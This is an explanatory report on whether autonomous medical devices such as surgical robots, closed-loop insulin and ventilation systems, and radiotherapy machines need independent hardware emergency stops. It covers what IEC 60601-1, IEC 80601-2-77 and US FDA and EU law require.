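# Hardware emergency stops and overrides for autonomous medical devices

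## What an emergency stop is and which medical devices act on their own

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine with one deliberate action to prevent or reduce harm. On factory machines it is usually a red button. Some medical devices move, inject or deliver energy without a person ordering each action, such as an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, an implanted defibrillator that shocks a dangerous heart rhythm, or a robot that mills bone to a plan. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Agler (2026) counts a device as autonomous if it can carry out certain tasks or make decisions with little or no human action. Regulators have to decide whether such devices must have a hardware override, which is a way for a person to take control even when the device's software has failed.

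In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a learned control program to perform appendectomies on live, anaesthetised rabbits with two robot arms and an electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with electric current. The program completed the operation in three of four animals. In the fourth, the left arm started in a joint posture from which it could not move well. A limit in the arm's controller halted it before the program had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand.

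Suppose that limit had not tripped, and the arm had begun to drag the grasper the wrong way with tissue in its jaws. An anaesthetised patient cannot pull away. Chinzei (2019), who led the project for the first international safety standard for surgical robots, writes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* that an event which does no harm outside the body can be fatal inside it. If someone presses the red emergency stop button, the question is whether the arm should go limp, freeze where it is, open its jaws or back out, and whether the cutting current should switch off at the same moment.

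### Stopping, blocking and taking over

A person triggers an emergency stop, while a device's own safety functions trigger a protective stop when they detect a fault or a breached limit. A joint limit stopped the robot this way in the fourth rabbit. The robot would also abort if an instrument shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall.

An interlock prevents a hazardous action from starting unless set conditions are met. The electrosurgical tool could fire in the rabbits only if the program's request passed a threshold and came twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed, and the operator's own interlock allowed it.

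Override is the broadest of these terms and covers any way a person takes control from the device, whether by stopping it or by replacing its commands. In the rabbit study, the surgeon could take back control of the arms at any moment, which would have overridden the program without stopping the robot.

Some medical devices adjust a treatment automatically based on a measurement of the patient's body, which engineers call physiologic closed-loop control. When a fault ends automatic control, such a device enters fallback mode. For example, an insulin pump that loses its glucose signal can stop calculating doses and go back to delivering insulin at a preset rate.

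*EndoRSI* (2026), which tested a self-steering endoscope in pig windpipes, recorded emergency stops separately from successes and ordinary failures, over 84 attempts in one round and 147 in the next. A success rate alone would combine emergency stops, which are safety events, with failures to reach the target, which are only a nuisance.

Industrial practice treats the emergency stop as a last resort. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a robot safety manual, describes it as an addition to other safeguards, never a replacement for them. Microsoft's company rule, *Robot Safety Basics*, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

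### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the motor's power. The medical examples below illustrate the categories but are not part of the standard.

| Stop category | What happens | Medical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motor loses power at once, and nothing controls how it comes to rest | A syringe pump is running too fast; its motor goes dead and the plunger stops advancing |
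| 1 | The motor keeps power while it slows under control, then loses it | A bone-milling robot slows along its planned path, comes to rest, and then its motors go dead |
| 2 | The motor slows under control and keeps its power afterwards | An arm holding the gallbladder out of the surgeon's way halts, and its motors go on holding it there |

A category 0 stop gives the least control over the motion. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of that company's arms brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, it stays on the path. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes a different kind of category 0 stop, "safe torque off", in which the drive electronics stop producing turning force. The motor then coasts, and an outside force such as gravity can keep it moving. Schneider Electric notes that the function is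 meant to prevent an unintended start, not to brake a moving motor. Because one category 0 arm may lock its joints while another sags, a hospital that finds "category 0" on a data sheet still has to ask about the brakes.

The manual on ManualsLib lists only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Both end with the power off, which suits a factory, where a machine without power is normally harmless. When a medical device loses power, that loss can itself harm the patient, so choosing a category is partly a clinical decision.

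### Two paths from the button to the motor

Whether a stop is independent depends on its wiring. In the simplest design, the button is an input to the device's main computer. The program checks that input many times a second. When it detects a press, it works out a stopping command and sends it to the motor drive, which slows the motor. This works only if the program is running and the drive is responding to its commands.

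The other path bypasses the computer. Current in a separate circuit holds a contactor closed, which is an electrically operated switch in the motor's supply. Pressing the button opens a contact in that circuit and stops the current, so a spring opens the contactor and the motor loses its supply. This works even if the computer has crashed or is commanding full speed. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, a drive manufacturer's page, gives contactor wiring for these stops. In a category 1 stop, the drive brings the machine to rest before the supply is cut, so the controlled slowdown still relies on working electronics.

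In this report, an "independent hardware override" is one that acts on the motor, pump or energy source without going through the software it is meant to overrule.

Software can stall during an operation. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a gallbladder operation on a live pig in which a veterinarian controlled the robot from a console. Feedback from the patient's side stalled for 3.7 minutes of a 32.5-minute robotic session and resumed only after a software restart. The robot was not autonomous, and the paper mentions the stall only to explain a gap in its motion data. But a stop button that depended on the stalled software might not have worked.

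The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, lists software errors, electromagnetic interference and component faults among the causes of unexpected robot motion. According to its manual, the safety-related parts of a control system face stricter requirements for design and testing. The manual does not exclude software from those parts, so an emergency stop could use well-tested electronics.

A safeguard can be independent of one part of a device and still depend on another. Yee and colleagues attribute the joint limit to the controller, not the learned program. The limit could therefore overrule the program, and did, but a fault in the controller might have disabled it.

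### Devices that already act without an order

Agler places medical devices on a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy, and several in ordinary use already have considerable autonomy. In automatic insulin delivery, a sensor repeatedly reads glucose, a program calculates each dose and a pump delivers it. Closed-loop ventilators adjust breathing support based on measurements of the patient, and closed-loop anaesthesia systems adjust drug doses the same way. An implanted defibrillator detects an abnormal heart rhythm and corrects it. It is hard to say what an emergency stop button would be for this device, because it is under the skin and the patient has often already collapsed when it acts.

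Agler's definition also includes software that only reads scans. Such software can mislead a doctor, but it has no motor or pump to stop.

Agler claims that closed-loop ventilation could let each caregiver look after more patients in a pandemic, but each caregiver would then spend less time within reach of any one machine. The slides list the risks that the device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, and that people who handle a device less may lose track of what it and the patient are doing. A stop button can't prevent harm that happens instantly, and when caregivers have lost track, it helps only if somebody notices the problem.

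Most surgical robots, by contrast, do very little on their own. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the 49 surgical robots they found in FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023 and rated them on a five-level scale:

- Level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously: 42 robots (86%).
- Level 2, where the robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task: 4 robots (8%). One of them removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map.
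- Level 3, where the robot also generates a plan for the individual patient: 3 robots (6%), used for milling bone, taking prostate biopsies and harvesting hair follicles.

None of the surgical robots reached level 4 or 5 autonomy. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon still reviews and decides what the robot should do.

A medical device's appearance does not show whether it acts on its own. In the two pig operations in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), humanoid robots stood at the table and held the instruments, but a senior surgeon controlled the surgery from a console.

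### What a level of autonomy measures

A level of autonomy describes how work is divided between person and machine. The main reference is IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report considers four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Common scales reduce these to a single number, usually from 0 to 5.

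Different authors rate the autonomy of the same machines differently. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4. Lee and colleagues rate most cleared robots at level 1, but *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. Chinzei notes that the technical report itself gives three methods of estimating autonomy and no way to convert between them. A rule that required a hardware override from level 4 upwards would cover bone-milling robots under the *Surgery 4.0* rating but not under Lee and colleagues' rating.

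A higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk, nor a lower level less, which Chinzei calls one of the technical report's most important messages. But autonomy can add new ways for a hazardous situation to arise, such as an operator losing track of events. Lee and colleagues agree that risk depends on the procedure. Even a robot under a surgeon's full control can injure someone if a motor runs out of control.

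### The gallbladder experiment and the work since

The best-known demonstration of surgical autonomy comes from Johns Hopkins University and its partners. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that their system succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. The organs were outside the body (ex vivo), and none had been used in training.

The system consists of two neural networks driving a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally control by hand. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the full paper, the first network processes the five latest camera frames every three seconds and issues an instruction in plain language, either the next step or a correction such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network turns the instruction and the camera images into roughly the next two seconds of motion. The first network chose the next step correctly 97%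 of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but picked the right correction only 70% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

In the experiment, the robot performed only one phase of gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 tasks in which it placed clips on the duct and the artery and cut between the clips. It paused for people to load clips and change tools. Press accounts, among them ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, overstated this by saying that the robot removed gallbladders.

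*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs. The conditions were easier than in live surgery. People had already dissected the tissue to expose the duct and artery, a third robot arm held it still, and the team had left out about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy. The tissue was also dead, so it did not bleed or move with breathing. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes automating a different part of the operation, dissecting the gallbladder from the liver, also on pig organs outside the body.

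The rabbit study extended learned control to living animals, but a surgeon still told the program which phase of the operation was under way, because the automatic phase detector agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps. The program controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds per animal and applied the cutting current for 3 to 5 of those seconds, which gives a bystander little time to notice a mistake and reach a button. Under its control, the instrument shafts stayed within 0.84 mm of the entry point. Every breach of the 5 mm limit that day happened while a human was steering. Three completed operations are little evidence of whether the program or a person is safer, but they are a reason not to assume that handing control back to a person always lowers the risk.

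Automatic camera control has gone further, and *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports its use throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo. Even so, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody has reached full autonomy and that AI in surgical robots still mainly assists clinicians. The machines that cut on their own in hospitals today follow a surgeon-approved plan. Learned programs that choose their next movement from a camera image have so far cut only in animals and on animal tissue.

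### Terms from the rulebooks

Essential performance is the clinical function whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk. For a surgical robot, Chinzei names two such functions: providing the information the surgeon needs to operate and controlling the instrument's motion.

A medical device is in a single fault condition when one safeguard has failed, or one abnormal condition is present, while everything else works. Designers of medical electrical equipment must show that the device remains acceptably safe in that condition. A frozen main computer is the obvious fault to consider when designing a stop button.

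A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a body such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and manufacturers must follow it only where a law, regulator or contract requires them to. Guidance describes how a regulator interprets the law and what evidence it expects, but manufacturers can usually comply with the law in another way. Chinzei, working from the draft of the surgical robot standard, expected many countries to make the standard mandatory. The draft contained no requirements specific to autonomy because, Chinzei explained, the field needed more experience first. The 2017 technical report covers autonomy but is not mandatory.

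## What the technical standards require of a stop

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires an emergency stop only where the device's other protection against moving parts could fail and leave an unacceptable risk. The stop must meet eleven conditions, on matters such as its colour, who can reach it and how someone resets it. None explicitly requires the stop to bypass the device's software, but other clauses make it hard to justify a stop that fails when the main computer does.

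By contrast, European machinery law requires emergency stops on most machines, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*. One likely reason for the difference is that stopping a medical device can hurt the patient. The rationale in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), the third edition of IEC 60601-1, treats reliable functioning as part of safety wherever a device supports life or interrupting treatment would be hazardous.

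### How the standards fit together

A developer begins with IEC 60601-1, which covers medical electrical equipment in general. Collateral standards, numbered IEC 60601-1-2 and upwards, each add requirements on one subject, such as alarms or closed-loop control. Particular standards, such as IEC 60601-2-1 or IEC 80601-2-77, each cover one type of device. Under IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020), a particular standard may change or delete requirements of the general standard and takes priority over it. The designer of a surgical robot therefore reads IEC 60601-1 as modified by the surgical standard.

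IEC's *Amendment 1* (2012) excludes the implantable parts of heart devices from the whole IEC 60601 series. A separate series, ISO 14708, covers them. The rules below on buttons and their colours therefore do not apply to an implanted defibrillator.

The current edition of the general standard, 3.2, combines the 2005 text with the 2012 and 2020 amendments. IEC (2020) lists it as valid with a stability date of 2028, which means the committee intends to leave the text unchanged until then.

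### When moving parts call for an emergency stop

Clause 9.2 covers moving parts. Shanghai Global Testing Services' *EN 60601-1 Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a laboratory's completed checklist for the European version of the standard, paraphrases the clause point by point. The maker has to reduce the risk from moving parts to an acceptable level, but some exposure may remain if the device can't work without it, as with a surgical robot that has to touch the patient.

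Most of the clause concerns trapping zones, which are places where a moving part could catch or crush part of someone's body. The maker can deal with a trapping zone in any of these ways:

- leave gaps of a size that the standard treats as safe;
- keep people at a safe distance;
- fit guards or other protective measures;
- permit movement only under continuous activation, which means that the part moves only while the operator keeps holding or pressing a control.

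If none of these suits the device's purpose, the maker has to limit the speed so that the operator can control the movement. The distance the part travels after someone operates the stop control must also not create an unacceptable risk.

This clause requires an emergency stop as a backup when the maker relies on a protective measure in the control system, such as a sensor that halts an arm before it reaches a person, and a single fault in that measure could create an unacceptable risk. The same applies to continuous activation, where the arm moves only while the operator holds down a control such as a pedal, if the pedal could stick down and the arm could then injure someone. A robot too slow and too weak to injure anyone, even with a fault, would not need an emergency stop.

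A note in IEC's 2012 amendment leaves the manufacturer to decide, under its own policy, whether a risk is acceptable. An assessor inspects that policy and the risk management file, which records how the manufacturer analysed and controlled each risk. Two companies with similar robots could therefore disagree about whether a stop is needed, and both could comply.

In its checklist for a 36-volt product called the 4 Wheeler Explorer, the laboratory in Shanghai marked every emergency stop condition as not applicable, with the remark "No emergency stopping device". Those conditions do not apply to a device without a stop, provided that the earlier parts of the clause did not require one. But the laboratory also recorded "No moving parts" and "No castor or wheels", although the product's name suggests that it has wheels. The checklist is therefore a better guide to what the clause contains than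 to how an assessor should apply it.

Continuous activation can suit an autonomous device such as a bone-milling robot, which could follow its plan by itself but move only while the surgeon holds down a pedal. The clause also requires the movement to be in the operator's field of view, so the surgeon would have to watch the robot. Continuous activation does not work for an insulin pump that adjusts its dose while the wearer sleeps.

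Clause 9 covers only mechanical hazards, so clause 9.2 would not by itself require an emergency stop on a syringe pump that gives ten times the intended dose. The pump has a moving plunger, but the drug causes the injury, and IEC puts protection against hazardous output in a separate clause, 12.4.

### The eleven conditions

A necessary emergency stop has to meet all the conditions in clause 9.2.4, which Shanghai Global Testing Services lists with the letters a to k. The checklist makes an exception for a switch that can interrupt all power. In plain words, the conditions are:

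- (a) The stop reduces the risk to an acceptable level.
- (b) The operator is close enough, and responds quickly enough, to prevent harm with it.
- (c) The operator can readily reach it.
- (d) It plays no part in normal operation.
- (e) Using it creates no further hazard and does not interfere with whatever someone must do to remove the original one.
- (f) It can break the full load of the circuit, including the current of a stalled motor.
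- (g) One single action stops the movement.
- (h) The part that a person presses is red and easy to tell from other controls.
- (i) That part carries the standard stop symbol or the word "STOP", on it or right beside it.
- (j) Once someone has used it, the device stays disabled until a person takes a deliberate and different action.
- (k) It suits its application.

An assessor can check the stop's colour, marking, single-action operation and reset by looking at the device and trying the button, but has to judge whether the operator would respond in time. Where the standard sets no pass criterion, the 2012 amendment requires the manufacturer to set one.

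The condition on the operator's response limits how much protection a maker can claim from a stop button. If a wrong cut takes half a second, the maker can't rely on a bystander to prevent it and would have to control that risk another way.

The condition that a stop must not create further hazards matters most in surgery. An arm could go limp, freeze or open its jaws when stopped, and the condition rules out any of these that would injure the patient but does not specify which to use. The safe response can differ between an arm holding a camera and one with a grasper closed on a blood vessel.

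A jammed motor draws much more current than a turning one, and a switch too small for that current can weld shut. The load condition therefore comes close to a hardware requirement, because something in the circuit has to be physically able to interrupt the current. A drive with "safe torque off" opens no contact, so it does not obviously meet the condition as worded. The standard allows equally safe alternatives, and the drive's maker would probably have to argue that it is one.

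An emergency stop must play no part in normal operation, so the pedal or touchscreen button that a surgeon uses to pause a robot does not qualify. The reset requirement prevents an accidental restart. On a typical mushroom-shaped button, the operator presses it to stop the machine and twists it to release the button.

None of the conditions specifies a stop category from IEC 60204-1, so they leave open whether the motors keep their power. Clause 9.2.5 also requires a means of releasing the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure, a protective measure or an emergency stop. Uncontrolled movement during the release must not create an unacceptable risk, and the maker has to consider what happens when someone removes a counterbalanced part and the rest of the machine can move. For a surgical robot, this implies that staff must be able to remove the instruments from the body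 when the motors aren't working. The checklist doesn't qualify the release requirement with "where necessary", as it does the emergency stop conditions.

### Whether the stop must be independent of the software

The eleven conditions would permit a stop signal to pass through the main computer, as long as something at the end of the path can cut the motor current. Other parts of the standard restrict this design further.

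A robot's main computer might run both the sensor check that keeps the arm away from people and the program that responds to the stop button. The robot needs the button because the sensor check might fail. If the computer freezes, both fail together, so the button does not meet condition (a), which requires it to reduce the risk.

According to Shanghai Global Testing Services' paraphrase of clause 4.7, two failures count as a single fault if one causes the other. A computer freeze that disables the stop button is therefore one fault, and the device has to remain acceptably safe when it happens. Designers need not plan for every pair of unrelated faults.

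In one example in IEC's 2012 amendment, a component's failure takes away essential performance, and the design must not let that failure also weaken the measures that control the resulting risk. In another example, an alarm that warns staff of a mains power failure needs its own backup power source. These examples are not separate requirements, but an assessor could reasonably cite them against a stop button that depends on the computer it is meant to override.

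Together, these clauses imply that a stop must keep working during the fault it is there for, but they do not rule out software. For example, they allow a second processor with its own program, power supply and switch in the motor circuit, which could keep working when the main computer freezes.

The standard is stricter about interlocks on movable guards than about emergency stops. If a component of an interlock is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop and be unable to start. The emergency stop conditions include no equivalent rule, so a broken wire could disable the button while the machine keeps running, and the only safeguard is the manufacturer's risk analysis. A circuit that needs current to hold the motor's contactor closed would meet the stricter rule, because a broken wire would stop the motor.

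### Clause 14.8 and the design of the system

Clause 14 sets requirements for devices that contain programmable electronics. It does not apply if the electronics contribute nothing to safety or essential performance, or if the maker shows that their failure leads to no unacceptable risk. A good hardware safeguard might help the maker of a simple device show this. The maker of a surgical robot can hardly use the exemption, because the electronics control the instruments' motion, and losing that control is an unacceptable risk by definition.

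Clause 14.8 covers architecture, which is how the designer divides the system into parts and connects them. It lists six measures that the architecture must use "where appropriate" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The examples on the right do not come from the standard.

| Measure in clause 14.8 | What it could mean for a stop |
|---|---|
| Components with high-integrity characteristics | A contactor with a very low chance of failing during the device's life |
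| Fail-safe functions | A brake that a spring closes whenever its power disappears |
| Redundancy | Two contactors in series, so that one can open if the other has welded shut |
| Diversity | A speed limit in software and a mechanical limiter that works on a different principle |
| Partitioning of functionality | A separate processor that handles only safety functions |
| Defensive design | A motor too weak, or a travel too short, to cause serious injury |

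The words "where appropriate" leave the choice to the manufacturer. An independent stop circuit would be a form of partitioning, often with some diversity, but the clause does not require one.

The architecture must also "take into consideration" a further list of items, including common cause failure and systematic failure. In a common cause failure, a single event disables two safeguards that the designer assumed would fail separately. A stop circuit that shares a power supply or a cable with the main computer is vulnerable to this. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake, so it is present in every copy. Two processors running the same faulty program will make the same error at the same moment, so redundancy without diversity does not protect against it.

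The list also includes the interval between tests and the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults that the device's self-checks can find. Both matter for an emergency stop because people rarely use it, so a contactor can stay welded shut for a year before somebody presses the button and discovers the fault. The maker has to consider everything on the list but does not have to reach a set level of reliability.

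The rest of clause 14 regulates how the maker works. The maker must follow a written plan to verify any function that controls a risk, including a stop that the programmable electronics carry out. The person with overall responsibility for validation, the final check that the system does its job safely, must be independent of the design team. After a modification, the maker must either apply the whole clause again or assess whether the earlier design documents are still valid. A company that retrains a learned control program several times a year would have to do one or the other each time. The assessment should be easier if the stop circuit is separate and the retraining has not changed it.

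### What the amendments changed

The 2012 amendment revised the concept of essential performance. The maker first identifies the clinical functions that the device needs for its purpose or that could affect safety. It then sets limits for each function between full function and total loss, in normal use and with a single fault. If exceeding a limit would create an unacceptable risk, that function is essential performance, and the maker must control the risk and verify that the control works.

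When a test calls for essential performance to continue, a device can pass by staying within its limits or by moving to a safe state "as defined by the manufacturer". The general standard therefore does not list safe states. One ventilator maker could define a safe state as continued breaths at a fixed rate, and another could define it as an open valve with a loud alarm, provided that each could justify the choice.

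The same amendment lets a maker replace any specific safety measure in the standard with an alternative if the remaining risk is acceptable and comparable. The maker can support this claim with scientific data, comparative studies or clinical opinion. A maker could therefore propose an alternative even where clause 9.2 calls for an emergency stop, and clinical opinion is fairly weak grounds for leaving out a physical safeguard.

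The 2020 amendment aligned the standard with the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. According to IEC, national committees considered 109 issues, accepted 78 for the amendment, and left the rest for a fourth edition planned for after 2024.

The account of clauses 9.2 and 14.8 above follows the 2005 wording. Neither amendment lists emergency stops or software architecture among its aims, but either could have changed details of these clauses. A designer has to check the clauses in edition 3.2, which the IEC sells.

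### Surgical robots

IEC 80601-2-77 covers equipment in which a programmable mechanism places, holds or moves surgical instruments. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019) calls this "robotically assisted surgical equipment". The committee avoided "surgical robot" partly because an earlier working group had defined a medical robot as equipment with some degree of autonomy, and some surgical machines have none. Regulators also objected that "robot" implied that the machine performed the operation instead of the surgeon. The committee agreed that the equipment only assists and that the surgeon keeps "some level of control or supervision".

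This premise of supervision would cover a surgeon who watches a robot mill bone, and probably the surgeon who stood ready to take over in the rabbit experiment, but not a machine that operates with no surgeon in attendance. The remaining risks of equipment that meets the standard are presumed acceptable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. A maker who removed the supervising surgeon would have trouble relying on that presumption.

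The published standard keeps the two items of essential performance that Chinzei named: information for the surgeon and control of the instrument's motion. A button that halts the arms should therefore not also switch off the endoscope picture, because the surgeon needs it to see what the instruments are holding and to remove the instruments.

The standard also defines its own "protective stop", which ends motion to control a risk but leaves the programmable system able to help the equipment resume. Elsewhere, the device's safety functions trigger a protective stop, but under this standard a person can also start one, so a surgeon's pause control could qualify. An emergency stop under the general standard, by contrast, leaves the equipment disabled until someone deliberately resets it.

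Under a note to the definition, the protective stop can be coordinated with switching off the energy to the instruments, including the cutting current, if the manufacturer's risk assessment requires it. The standard therefore does not require current and motion to stop together in every case. However, the manufacturer's single-fault analysis must take account of other energy-using equipment working alongside the robot. An electrosurgical unit or a laser must also meet its own particular standard.

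The general rule on continuous activation requires that the operator can see the movement, which is awkward to apply in an operating room. A surgeon at a console is looking at the inside of the patient, and an assistant at the table may be the one who can see an arm closing on somebody's hand. Any changes to that rule or to the emergency stop conditions would be in clause 201.9. The IEC's free preview ends before that clause, so a developer needs the full text. The standard can add very little on architecture, since its contents list shows the clause on programmable systems starting on the same page as four others.

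Annex CC tabulates the differences between an emergency stop and a protective stop, and Annex BB gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. The contents list labels both annexes "informative", which means that they offer guidance and a robot could comply with the standard without following them. The preview does not include the table in Annex CC.

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), an amendment, leaves the stop requirements in clause 201.9 and Annex CC unchanged. It updates references to other standards and revises the rules on indicator lights, such as a yellow light for cutting and a blue one for coagulation.

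The draft revision, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), newly excludes equipment for radiotherapy, nuclear medicine and radiation dosimetry from its scope. Other standards would have to cover the stop on a robotic arm that positions a patient for radiation treatment. The new scope still refers to robotically *assisted* equipment and has no separate category for autonomous machines. The body of the draft could nonetheless contain new requirements on autonomy or stopping, which makers should check for before the text becomes final.

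### Rehabilitation robots, closed-loop devices and radiotherapy machines

The IEC also sells the standards for these devices, and free extracts generally include the scope but not the clauses on stopping. The general standard still shows part of what a developer must do.

IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots that physically interact with patients whose movement is impaired, such as a powered frame that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill. Trapping zones are a central concern because the robot holds the person it moves. Clause 9.2 of the general standard applies unless IEC 80601-2-78 changes it, so an emergency stop is required only under certain conditions, and the patient must have a quick and safe way out. Releasing a patient who cannot stand is harder, and a stop that let the frame go limp could cause a fall.

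IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, such as those that adjust insulin, anaesthetic drugs or breathing support. The 2020 edition's title, as listed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, refers to requirements for developing these controllers. It is a collateral standard, so it applies alongside the general standard and any particular standard for the pump or ventilator.

The standard's counterpart to a stopped state is the fallback mode, which usually keeps some treatment going. The device has to detect a fault before it can enter this mode. If a glucose sensor reads too high and the controller accepts the reading, the pump keeps giving too much insulin, no fallback begins, and someone has to intervene by hand. A frozen controller cannot carry out its own fallback, and clause 14.8 gives the designer good reason to put that function in a separate part of the system.

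IEC 60601-2-1 covers electron accelerators for radiotherapy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Electrical Equipment* (2018) gives their beam energy range as 1 to 50 MeV (million electronvolts). The treatment head and the couch come under clause 9.2 because they are moving parts, but the beam does not, so the rules for shutting it off have to come from the particular standard.

India's current version of the accelerator standard is identical to the IEC text of 1998, which the IEC has since revised. A hospital that sees "complies with IEC 60601-2-1" on a data sheet should therefore ask which year's edition the device meets.

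The table shows what the standards require for each type of device. "Conditional" means that the manufacturer must fit an emergency stop if a single fault in a protective measure or in continuous activation could create an unacceptable risk.

| Device type | Emergency stop required? | Independent hardware required? | State after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment with moving parts (IEC 60601-1) | Conditional | Not stated, but the stop should survive the fault it is there for | Disabled until a deliberate reset, with no new hazard and a way to release the patient |
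| Surgical robots (IEC 80601-2-77) | Conditional, subject to changes in clause 201.9 | Not stated in IEC 60601-1; check clause 201.9 | Emergency stop: disabled until reset. Protective stop: motion ends and the system can resume |
| Rehabilitation robots (IEC 80601-2-78) | Conditional, unless the particular standard changes this | Not stated in IEC 60601-1; check the particular standard | Disabled until reset, with a way to release the patient, unless the particular standard changes this |
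| Closed-loop drug, insulin and breathing devices (IEC 60601-1-10) | Clause 9.2 does not require one for a wrong dose; check the standard for the pump or ventilator | Not stated in clause 14.8, which leaves the architecture to the maker | Fallback mode after a detected fault |
| Radiotherapy accelerators (IEC 60601-2-1) | Conditional for moving parts; check the particular standard for the beam | Check the particular standard | Moving parts: disabled until reset. Beam: check the particular standard |
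| Implanted heart devices (ISO 14708 series) | Outside IEC 60601 | Outside IEC 60601 | Outside IEC 60601 |

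## What United States and European law requires

Neither the United States nor the European Union currently requires every autonomous medical device to have an independent hardware override. European law comes closer, requiring an emergency stop on most devices that count as machinery, such as surgical robots, and requiring that faults in the control software not create hazards. In the United States, whether a device needs an emergency stop depends mainly on the rules for its type and the maker's own risk analysis.

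### How a standard becomes a duty in the United States

According to Agler's summary, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry low risk and have to meet only general controls, the basic duties that apply to all devices. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices carry high risk, and the maker usually has to prove safety and effectiveness in an application for premarket approval.

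Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. If a moderate-risk device has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new device type with its own special controls, which later devices of that type must also meet.

Autonomy does not automatically put a device in Class III. Moon Surgical's Maestro system, one of Agler's examples, has a 510(k) number (K242323), although its software recognises surgical instruments in the camera picture and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. But Agler warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device can change its class, so the new version may need premarket approval.

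Special controls are binding, and the FDA could use them to require a hardware override for a particular type of device. Its regulation on powered exoskeletons, motorised frames that help people with paralysed legs to walk, requires the maker to verify and validate manual override controls "if present", so a maker can leave them out. For insulin pumps that take dosing commands from a separate controller, the special controls require evidence that treatment stays safe when communication is lost. A pump that returned to a preset rate could meet that requirement without a stop button.

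The FDA sets new special controls for new types of device. *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from the agency's device centre, includes the FDA's 9 September 2026 announcement of a classification for a "cooperative powered surgical assist device" used in ear, nose and throat surgery. Makers of similar devices should check the special controls in that classification before deciding how their machine will stop.

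The FDA's radiation standards do contain some explicit rules on stopping. Under the standard for CT scanners, 21 CFR 1020.33, the operator must be able to end the X-ray exposure at any time during a scan longer than half a second, and must then reset the scanner before starting another. If a fault affects data collection, the scanner must end the exposure automatically, using either a backup timer or devices that monitor the equipment. CT scanners are used for imaging rather than treatment, and the standard lets the manufacturer decide how to wire the operator's control. Still, it is a precedent for requiring both a manual stop and an automatic one.

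Most technical standards are voluntary in the United States. The FDA publishes a list of those it recognises, and a maker can declare that a device conforms to one of them instead of submitting full test data on the same point. A maker who does not follow a recognised standard has to convince the reviewers with other evidence, which usually takes longer. A maker who declares conformity with IEC 60601-1 must fit an emergency stop wherever that standard requires one, and federal law prohibits falsifying the declaration.

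Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have required device companies to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for managing design and production. ISO 13485 requires the maker to use the results of risk management in the design. If the risk analysis for a bone-milling robot relies on a stop button, the maker has to specify, verify and validate that button, even though no regulation mentions one.

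The 510(k) comparison can also preserve an emergency stop, but only in device types whose earlier models had one. If the predicate has a stop and the new robot does not, the maker has to show that the new robot is as safe without it. After clearance, the maker may need a new 510(k) to remove the stop, because the rules require one for a design change that could significantly affect safety.

### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

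The FDA's main guidance on devices that adjust their own treatment is *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers closed-loop ventilators, anaesthesia machines and insulin delivery systems, among others. Parts of it may apply to pacemakers and other implants, but the FDA warns that implants raise further issues that the guidance does not cover.

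The FDA's guidance is not binding. Its design recommendations rely on fault detection, fallback modes, limits on delivery and a user who can take over. They do not include an emergency stop button or any other hardware override.

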